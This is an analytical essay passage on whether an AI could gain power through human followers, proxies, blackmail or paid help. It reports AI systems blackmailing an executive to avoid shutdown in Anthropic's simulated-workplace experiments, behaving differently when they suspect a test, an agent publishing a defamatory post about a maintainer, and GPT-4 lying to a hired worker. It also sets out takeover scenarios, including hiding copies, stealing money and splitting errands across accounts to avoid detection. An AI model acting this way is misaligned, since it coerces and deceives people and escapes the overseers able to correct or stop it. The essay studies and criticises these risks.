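Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks more independence for AI is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in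 their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Some people expect humans to hand control to AI but don't want them to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the AI industry's "silent consensus." He said in a lecture at Harvard that people share it because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. People who think this way might give up control with little persuasion from the AI.

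A good track record is weaker evidence for trusting an AI adviser than for trusting a self-driving car. Supporters of handing over decisions often point to these cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. The politician likewise trusts the AI because it has done better than people in the past. But a car's record covers a huge number of similar journeys, and anyone can count the crashes. A government seldom faces the same decision twice and rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A car's safety record also gives little reason to trust an adviser that might be waiting for one particular opportunity to lie.

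Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is also hard to apply to the LessWrong scenario. The AI there summarises documents, answers questions and comments on bills, all of which are tasks. The politician makes every decision and could truthfully say that no AI governs the state.

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might help with the adviser problem more directly than a ban on government by AI, because officials are more likely to defer to a system whose reasoning they can't follow. But the limits would not remove the problem, since people in the laptop experiment followed a bare recommendation on a question they could easily have thought through themselves.

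## Gaining power through human followers

An AI that won one politician's trust could act through that politician's office, but it would need the cooperation of far more people to take over a country. Researchers who worry about existential risk often cite Lenin and Hitler, who started with very little and won control of states by attracting followers. These researchers argue that an AI more capable than they were could do the same through human proxies.

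### Control through words

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to seize control. He writes that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words "to convince millions of others to win the requisite physical contests". An AI can also use words, so it would not need a body if it could entice or coerce people into acting for it.

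Ord describes one way an AI might gain power with human help, which he offers as a lower bound on what is possible, not as a forecast. The AI hides copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, takes over millions of other machines and steals money through them. It then gets human help through propaganda, blackmail or payment. Human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. By that point the AI would be about as powerful as a rich criminal organization and much harder to get rid of. Finally it tries for far more power, perhaps by blackmailing the leaders of major countries or promising them future power.

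The dictators show that a human-level mind can gain enormous power largely by directing other people. Ord infers that we should assume vastly more intelligent entities could do the same. That follows only if the dictators succeeded through abilities that an AI would share. Stalin is a doubtful example, because he rose less through oratory than through his post as the Communist Party's general secretary, which let him appoint officials who then owed him their careers.

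Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a longer story about a misaligned AI called Sable. As Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarizes it, copies of Sable escape from the company that built it, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. They can also draw on people who think Sable is their AI boyfriend and want to prove their love. But Sable gains control by secretly causing an epidemic, not through these admirers. The desperate world gives it huge amounts of computing power to look for cures and puts AI to work throughout the economy, so even people who don't love Sable come to depend on it.

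Alexander finds the plot needlessly dramatic. He expects people to hand much of the economy to AI without any epidemic, simply because it is profitable. If he is right, devoted followers matter even less to whether an AI gains power.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the story as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say any one path is unlikely but many paths lead to the same outcome. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their book relies on parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. The dictators were real, so they are a better test of whether someone can gain power by talking.

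### An efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, grew out of its author's argument with a friend who thought that power works mostly like an efficient market. In an efficient stock market, traders buy up any obvious bargain, so its price rises before most people can profit from it. Similarly, ambitious people have always looked for easy routes to power, and when someone finds a new one, others copy it or block it. A hacker can take control of a computer suddenly, but people in a society notice that something odd is happening and push back.

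Societies also learn from past failures. For example, West Germany's 1949 constitution let its highest court ban parties that set out to abolish democracy, because its drafters remembered how Hitler had used elections.

The post cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as examples of people who gained power through followers. An AI could choose a human proxy, or more realistically many of them, and help them take over a nation. The author expects an AI to have much quicker routes to power and uses this one only to show that success is possible.

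One argument is that dictators have to bargain with the people around them but still have enough power to order weapons and infrastructure, as Stalin did with his atomic bomb. An AI could use a dictator to build the machines that would later make people unnecessary, and modern surveillance would help it check that subordinates obeyed. This seems right. A dictatorship would give an AI enough control for most purposes, so the difficulty is in gaining one.

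The author also denies that the dictators were just lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, although the author concedes that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist. Such open ambition is rare in the general population but common among dictators, which the author takes as evidence that dictators were successfully working towards a goal.

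This shows that people seldom become dictators without trying, but not that trying works. If one adult in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, a country with 50 million adults has 5,000 such people. If one of them becomes dictator, an ambitious person's chance was only 1 in 5,000, even if every dictator in the country's history was ambitious. The author accepts that most ambitious people fail, and therefore recommends backing many at once.

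### How the three leaders came to power

Hitler was already a gifted speaker in the early 1920s, but his party won only 2.6% of the vote in 1928. Then the economy collapsed. In July 1932, with about six million people out of work, the Nazis won 37%, and in November they fell back to 33%. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933 because Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and other conservatives thought they could control him and persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. The historian Henry Ashby Turner, who studied that final month closely, stressed how easily it could have ended differently. Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw attributes the appointment more to these insiders' misjudgements than to anything Hitler did.

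His speeches still mattered, because without millions of votes and a private army of several hundred thousand men, the conservatives would have had no reason to bargain with him. But he persuaded only about a third of the voters, during a catastrophe he hadn't caused, and it was people already in office who then gave him power.

Lenin was in Switzerland when a revolution overthrew the tsar in early 1917. Germany, then at war with Russia, let him travel home by train, hoping he would weaken its enemy. His Bolshevik party gained support quickly by promising peace to exhausted soldiers and land to peasants. The party seized power through the Petrograd soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers that Leon Trotsky led and the city's troops were inclined to obey. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch attributes the party's success more to its openness and its roots in factories and barracks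 than to Lenin's personal command. In elections a few weeks later, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, and they had to fight a long civil war to stay in power.

Lenin's attempt to direct his party by letter in 1917 is relevant to what an AI could do with text alone. He spent that summer and early autumn in hiding. In September he wrote demanding an immediate uprising, and the party's Central Committee set the letters aside. In October he came to a meeting in disguise, argued his case in person and won by ten votes to two. Circumstances had changed in the meantime, so his presence may not explain the whole difference, but his letters had failed to persuade even comrades of many years.

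Bonaparte failed to persuade legislators at the decisive moment of the 1799 coup. Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the five directors who governed France, planned the coup and needed a popular general to carry it out. On the coup's second day, Bonaparte spoke so badly to the two legislative chambers that deputies in the lower one shouted for him to be outlawed and grabbed at him. His brother Lucien, who presided over that chamber, went outside and told the soldiers that a few deputies with daggers were terrorizing the others. The soldiers then cleared the hall.

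These three cases don't show that persuasion alone is enough to gain power. In each, the leader's skill mattered because there was also a war or an economic collapse, an organization that could act in the streets, and allies inside the state. The post's author could reply that a superintelligence would find such allies and use such crises better than any human. Perhaps it would, and AI itself may cause the next crisis, for instance through mass unemployment.

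### Bonds and borrowed standing

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws a lesson from history similar to Ord's, that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination could take control of important institutions. Coordination might be the easiest of these for an AI, since copies that share a goal could do much of a party's office work without quarrelling. But the copies couldn't march, guard a building or vote in a soviet, so the AI would need people who were willing to take risks.

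Followers usually have some reason to take risks for a leader. Bonaparte's soldiers had won battles under him. Lenin had spent years in Siberia and abroad for his cause, and Hitler had gone to prison after a failed coup, so their followers could see what they had given up. People wouldn't see an AI as having a career or freedom to lose, so it would have a harder time proving its commitment, though some might see it as a martyr if it were shut down.

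One critic of takeover stories argued that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won obedience through personal presence, oratory and a record of achievement, and that it is much less clear how an AI could inspire such loyalty by text or video. The critic also doubted that an AI would learn to handle people at all. AIs have since succeeded at persuading strangers, which weakens this doubt but doesn't show that an AI can lead people.

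Hitler's case gives more support to the idea that an AI without legal standing could gain power through followers. He gave up his Austrian citizenship in 1925 and was stateless for nearly seven years, so he couldn't run for office in Germany. In February 1932 a Nazi minister in the small state of Brunswick gave him a minor government post, which made him a German citizen in time for that spring's presidential election. His followers gained standing first and could then pass some of it on to him because the law could recognize a person as a citizen. An AI would have to leave the standing with its followers and rule through them.

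The same critic warns that an AI with a human front man would depend on him for the loyalty of everyone else. A commenter replied that people without any title have often held power by guiding a ruler, but conceded that the ruler sometimes stops listening.

The three leaders are examples of this danger, because each was for a time someone else's proxy. Papen and his allies wanted the support of Hitler's voters, but lost control of him within months. Sieyès wanted Bonaparte's military backing and was out of power within weeks. Germany did better with Lenin, who took Russia out of the war in 1918, but he already wanted to do that. A superintelligence would presumably choose its proxies more carefully than Papen did, and it could make itself hard to do without. Still, a proxy with enough popular support to take over a state could also ignore whoever helped him.

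### Who would follow an AI?

The post's author thinks a superintelligent AI would find followers easily. People with "AI psychosis" already act in the interests of chatbot characters and sometimes ruin their own lives for them, and the author expects smarter models to win over healthier people too. The author also thinks a god that answers prayers would attract followers more easily than one that doesn't.

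The post's own discussion of religion gives some reason for doubt. Adults already have beliefs that compete with new ones, so religions have found converts hard to get and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption by rulers. Growth through birth rates would take an AI a long time. Most of the devoted chatbot users seen so far have posted text on behalf of a persona, which is far from joining an uprising. Another *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions Truth Terminal, an AI account with 250,000 Twitter followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. Those followers only had to click a button, so their number doesn't show that an AI could recruit people who would risk being shot, as Lenin's followers did.

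One commenter on the post suggests a more modest role for the AI, in which a likeable but not especially clever system might attract several talented people and introduce them to one another. Five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted one another through the AI, could achieve a lot. The AI would connect them rather than direct them, and the important bonds would be among the people. But the commenter also notes that young engineers and security experts, the most useful recruits, seem unusually resistant to falling for a chatbot.

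The heads of AI companies would be the most valuable recruits. According to the post, they are more inclined than most people to expect good things from AI, and their products write code that runs almost everywhere and reach almost a billion users. They also have the social bonds and standing that an AI lacks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An AI that had won over such a leader would benefit from this loyalty without having earned it. But the staff would have to keep following the leader once the instructions became strange, and they know better than most people how an AI can mislead someone.

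### A thousand attempts

An AI could in principle make up for long odds by backing many human proxies. Suppose each attempt to take over a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The probability that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. With 6,900 attempts, it would be roughly 50%. An AI that holds millions of conversations a day might be able to manage that many proxies, though no human conspirator could.

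The sum depends on the word "independent". All of these attempts would have the same planner and probably similar methods, so investigators who uncovered one would know what to look for in the others. Suppose that the AI makes its attempts one after another, and that each has some chance of exposing the whole scheme and ending it. If p is the chance of success per attempt and q the chance of exposure, the chance of succeeding within n attempts is p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]. With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

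| Chance that an attempt exposes the scheme | Success within 1,000 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When each attempt is much more likely to expose the AI than to succeed, extra attempts hardly help, because somebody will almost certainly catch the AI before one succeeds. Making all the attempts at once wouldn't avoid the problem. If each attempt carried a 1 in 100 risk of exposure, a thousand attempts would produce about ten exposures, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 23,000.

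Attempts can also fail together without anyone being caught. Perhaps the AI's method has only a 1 in 100 chance of working on human societies at all, and if it does work, each attempt succeeds 1 time in 100. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is now only about 1%, because in 99 cases out of 100 the method doesn't work at all. Similarly, the claim that many paths lead to an AI takeover is convincing if the paths have different weak points, but much less so if they all require that nobody stops the AI in time.

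Exposure doesn't always end a conspiracy, though. Hitler served about nine months of a five-year sentence for his failed coup of 1923, and Lenin took power less than four months after a failed uprising in July 1917 forced him into hiding. Hitler had sympathetic judges, and both men had comrades who kept their parties going. An AI might have neither, and its developers could retrain it or shut it down. But copies of it might survive elsewhere, and the police might mistake a failed attempt for ordinary fraud and never look for an AI behind it. The table shows the risk that people recognize the scheme and act against it, which could be much lower than the risk that something goes visibly wrong.

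Critics of the Sable story disagree about how much of an obstacle human suspicion would be. The *Book Review* that mentions Truth Terminal lists three "hard steps" in the plot, one of which is that nobody works out what is happening in a way that leads to a coordinated response. The reviewer still expects that plenty of people would be suspicious and that it would make little difference, much as countries kept adding lead to petrol for decades despite clear warnings. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the secrecy implausible. In the story, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus argues that by the time such a system exists, people may well have lived through enough visible trouble with AI to be alert to it.

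Leaded petrol is a poor comparison for a seizure of power because it harmed people slowly and threatened few powerful interests. Anyone who starts to gain political power threatens others who already have some, and the idea of an efficient market is right about that. Kraus adds that a superintelligence might face billions of capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't be able to keep those agents on their side and that the agents might collude. If they did, many of the most capable competitors would no longer hold the superintelligence in check.

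### Persuasion tools in human hands

An AI might also shift power without trying to gain any itself. In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, described "persuasion tools" that people could use on one another. Some would test which messages work on which audiences, some would choose what people read, and some would chat with them directly. A "coach" would study a target's history and tell the user what to say next.

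These tools don't need goals of their own, and their lack of social bonds hardly matters because the people using them already have bonds. A party member who gets her arguments from an AI coach is still a neighbour or cousin to the people she talks to. Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use such tools to keep members and win new ones, leaving fewer, stronger and more unified ideologies. He thought progress would be gradual and the damage to public reasoning fairly modest, but he still gave about a 5% chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment.

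Small advantages can add up if people pass messages on. If each person who accepts an idea passes it to one other new believer on average, the number of new believers stays level. A tool that raised this average to 1.1 would make the twentieth round of new believers about six times as large as the first (1.1^19). Growth like this wouldn't last, because movements run out of receptive people and their rivals can buy the same tools.

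The closest experimental evidence suggests that an AI might gain little by coaching its followers to persuade others, since elite debaters hardly improved after training with a tool based on a persuasive AI. But they used the tool only beforehand, and an AI that supplied each reply during the conversation might help more. The effects of AI persuasion also tend to fade over several months, which a movement could counter because members who meet every week keep reminding one another what they believe.

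People disagree about who would gain. One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument expected truth to do better as more people learned to use a new medium, as he thought had happened with print and radio. Kokotajlo replied that science and financial markets reward accuracy but that politics and religion don't seem to. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that if AI made everyone persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly. Another replied that the owners of the most expensive machines might keep the advantage for themselves. That seems more likely while a few companies own the best systems, though power could spread if good tools become cheap.

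One worry raised in 2026 is that people could serve a misaligned AI without knowing it. Scientists increasingly consult AI about their work, and a misaligned system might persuade one of them to do something harmful by making it look like reasonable research. The scientist would supply the training, the laboratory and the permission to use it, and colleagues would see a familiar person doing a normal job. The AI would need only someone who took its advice, not a follower. Ordinary safety reviews, which require other people to approve risky work before it starts, offer some protection, and they work the same way whether a bad idea came from the AI or the scientist.

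## Blackmail, threats and paid help

People who don't trust an AI, like it or believe in its cause might still do what it wants because they fear what will happen if they refuse, or because they want the money. But threats and offers only work if people believe them, and they may not believe a stranger with no reputation.

### When a threat works

Giving in to a threat costs something, and refusing makes the threatened harm more likely. If people weigh the two sensibly, someone gives in when

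H × (p − q) > C

where H is the harm, p is the chance that it happens if the target refuses, q is the chance that it happens anyway if the target complies, and C is the cost of complying.

Suppose a blackmailer has photographs that would cost a manager $100,000 if they came out. The most he should pay depends on what he believes about the blackmailer:

| The manager's belief | Chance of exposure if he refuses | Chance of exposure if he pays | Most worth paying |
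| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The blackmailer means the threat and will stop once paid | 80% | 10% | $70,000 |
| The blackmailer means the threat but will probably expose him anyway | 80% | 70% | $10,000 |
| The blackmailer is probably bluffing | 15% | 10% | $5,000 |

The manager is equally afraid of refusing in the first two cases, but paying hardly makes him safer in the second. So a blackmailer has to seem both ruthless and reliable. Reliability is especially hard to prove when the threat is to release information. A kidnapper can return a hostage, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a photograph. A blackmailer who has been paid once also has a reason to ask again. If the manager expects a demand for $15,000 to lead to four more like it, the real cost is $75,000, and he should refuse even in the first case.

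Human criminals partly solve this problem by building a reputation. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a company's files and demand money, often keep one name for years so that victims can learn how the gang treated others who paid. A reputation is still a weak guarantee. When police from several countries seized the LockBit gang's servers in February 2024, the servers still held data from victims who had paid. An AI could build such a reputation only by keeping one name, which would help investigators link its crimes.

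An AI's lack of affection for people could make its threats more believable, because pity wouldn't hold it back. But people's distrust of the AI would make those threats less effective, because they would doubt that it would stop once they complied. A purely calculating AI also might not carry out its threat, since exposing someone who has already refused gains it nothing unless future targets hear about it.

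### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents choose harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement. VentureBeat reported that the researchers put 16 models from several companies into simulated workplaces where they could read and send email without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. Claude wrote to Johnson that the board and others would receive proof of the affair if he went ahead with the shutdown, and ended the message with "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

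Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed him anyway. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

The models' leverage came from access to Johnson's email and from his bonds with his family and colleagues, so they didn't need him to like or trust them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 also faked some authority by posing as an automated security system. It told Johnson's wife about the affair and falsely claimed that company policy required the disclosure.

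The executive, Johnson, was fictional, however, so the experiments measured how often models would try blackmail, not how often it would succeed. A real person in his position would have had good reasons to refuse. If he cancelled the shutdown, the AI would keep the secret and its email account, and could threaten him again whenever anyone proposed replacing it. He might do better to have a colleague cut off its access before it could send anything. A copy of the AI running on computers the company didn't control would be in a much stronger position.

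Critics have mostly attacked the scenario for being contrived. It combines a secret affair, a deadline a few hours away and only one person who can stop the shutdown, which would rarely occur together in real life. Anthropic itself stressed that it had limited the models' choices to force certain actions, according to Fortune (2025). *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived".

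A model might therefore suspect a test and behave differently. Claude blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that models blackmailed because they saw the scenario as obvious fiction and were playing the villain. It also means that a model that behaves well in such tests may behave worse when it believes the situation is real.

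### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. In experiments on an older model, training it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data, which is encouraging because those conversations looked nothing like the test.

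But Anthropic distrusted the results for Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's report, which says that Haiku often remarked that it was being tested, and that its behaviour in the tests might not match what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic also admits that its checks can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

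Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't necessarily make it behave worse. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes running the same blackmail scenario on a specially trained version of Qwen, a Chinese model, which blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When the researchers added a statement that the company and its mailbox were real, the number ranged from 8 to 20 depending on where they put the statement, which is no clear change. This model seldom suspected a test even without the statement, so the result may not apply to Claude. Blackmail did increase when the model's main instructions put results ahead of ethics.

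Zhang and colleagues tried to make their own tests more realistic by writing 35 workplace scenarios in which a model doing routine tasks encounters pressure, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. The table covers six of the ten models tested and gives the percentage of each model's responses that another AI model judged misaligned. The misconduct includes deception and sabotage as well as coercion, so these figures are not blackmail rates.

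| Model | Pressure and opportunity | Opportunity only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Some models as capable as these hardly ever behave this way, so the behavior is evidently not inevitable at this level of capability. That is relevant to whether developers will build a misaligned superintelligence. It is little help in judging how well such a system's threats would work, because its willingness to make them is already a premise of the argument about superintelligence.

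### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. The agent behind the account then posted a link to a blog article it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison (2026) gives an early account). According to 404 Media, the article also accused him of "gatekeeping".

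In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to be involved in any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. Teaching an AI agent that would never join the community was no use to the project.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

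A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to take revenge. Shambaugh finds it remarkable that the file was so tame, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model behave badly.

Nobody can verify the operator's story, because there is no public record of the operator's conversations with the agent. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without specific direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. It later apologized, which a troll would have been less likely to do. But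 the operator stayed anonymous and could have invented the file. 404 Media was more sceptical about such agents in general, noting that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people.

The pressure didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including. But about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's article rather than to his account or the original discussion. The comments suggest that an unknown agent can damage someone's reputation among strangers, though they weren't a representative sample.

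The attack was also poorly designed to coerce Shambaugh. The agent had already published its accusations and didn't offer to withdraw them if he changed his mind, so giving in would have done little to protect him. A private warning would have given him more reason to comply. The article might still influence other maintainers, who now know what could happen if they turn an agent away. Shambaugh worries less about this agent than about someone using a hundred of them to harass thousands of people.

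### From one hired worker to a marketplace

Payment avoids some of the problems with threats. An AI can't prove in advance that it will stop blackmailing someone, but it can pay part of a fee upfront. A paid helper also has less reason to resent the AI or call the police.

The best-known early example is a 2023 test in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC Evals, which ran the test, reports in *The TaskRabbit example* that its researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. People often retell the story as if hiring a human was the model's own idea. The researchers also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250, and one of them did all the clicking and typing on the model's instructions.

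GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker opened the account within minutes. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, a researcher replaced the model's reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The worker then jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and, without being told to lie, claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved two puzzles and got a tip and a five-star review, but the second answer arrived too late to work.

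By 2026, AI agents could hire people without a researcher operating the website for them. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people for physical and online tasks, opened on 1 February (Built In, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 32.7% of the listings had come through channels meant for software. The share posted by AIs may have been different, because a person could have used those channels and an AI could have used the ordinary website. Workers could not reliably tell whether a client was an AI, because the site labelled almost every client as human, including all of those using the software channels.

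Three months later, AI clients still seemed to be a minority. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, 778 from RentAHuman and one from two rival marketplaces combined. The sites labelled 72 of the tasks as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by a human, though the labels may be wrong. The 72 came from only 20 client names.

Willing workers were easier to find than paying work. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, although a few popular listings drew many of them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

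RentAHuman holds a client's payment in escrow until the task is complete, so workers have to trust the marketplace more than the client. This helps a client that nobody knows. But escrow doesn't make workers loyal, and they may quit when a job becomes frightening, accept a better offer or report the job to the police. Wages keep people working for companies for years, but an AI can't sign an employment contract as a company can.

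### Who owns the money and who is answerable

The money in the 2023 test belonged to the researchers. On a marketplace, the money normally belongs to whoever opened the account or gave the agent access to a card. AI systems earn no wages of their own, as Grace points out, so a misaligned AI would have to spend its owner's money or steal some.

Cryptocurrency would make this easier, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, whoever the legal owner is. Built In says that RentAHuman pays workers in cryptocurrency. But JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, reports that payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Banks can freeze such payments and ask who is behind them. The site told the lawyer that its tasks weren't available in Iran, but that restriction applies to workers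 rather than clients.

JURIST discusses who the other party to the contract is when an agent hires someone. It could be the agent's developer, the account's owner or the marketplace, but not the agent, which has no legal identity. A worker who doesn't get paid may not know whom to sue.

Criminal responsibility is even harder to establish. An agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent, so that no worker would know enough to be guilty. The person who set up the agent might never have seen or expected its instructions. Criminal law usually requires someone to have intended the harm, known about it or recklessly ignored the risk, and in such a case perhaps nobody did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists liability for an agent's unlawful instructions as an open question.

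Unlike a human crime boss, an AI can't go to prison if a hired helper talks, so the law has to deter it indirectly, by giving its owner or the marketplace a reason to supervise it. Legislators could make account owners responsible for whatever their agents order. That would help with careless owners like the one behind the attack on Shambaugh, but much less with an AI that had escaped its owner and was using a stolen account.

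### Why more targets bring more risk

An AI that could read millions of emails might find something damaging about many people. Threatening more of them would make it more likely that somebody gave in, but also that somebody reported the threat. Suppose it threatens 50 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving in and a 5% chance of reporting the threat. The chance that at least one gives in is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9^50), and the chance that at least one reports it is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50).

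The AI could instead approach people one at a time and stop when someone complied. With the same figures, and assuming everyone else ignores the threat, the chance of getting one person to comply before anyone reports it is 10/(10 + 5), or two in three. The chance of getting ten people to comply before any report is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. On these numbers, blackmail might get an AI one useful administrator, but it would be a poor way to build an organization. People who comply at first may also report the threat later, when the demands get worse.

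The result depends heavily on the share of people who would report a threat, and nobody knows that figure for threats from an AI. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the chance that none of the 50 officials reported the threat would rise to about 61%. People with more to hide would presumably be less likely to report a threat. But one public report could encourage other targets to do the same, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

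A reported threat might also not lead back to the AI, unless the AI identified itself in the first message, as in Anthropic's scenario.

Paid errands carry less risk per person, because someone who has photographed a shopfront for $25 has nothing alarming to report. An AI could therefore hire far more people than it could safely blackmail. The marketplace might have the best chance of catching it, because it can see all of a client's tasks together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that marketplaces check for combinations of tasks that look harmless separately, but this would be harder if the AI spread its errands over many accounts and several sites.
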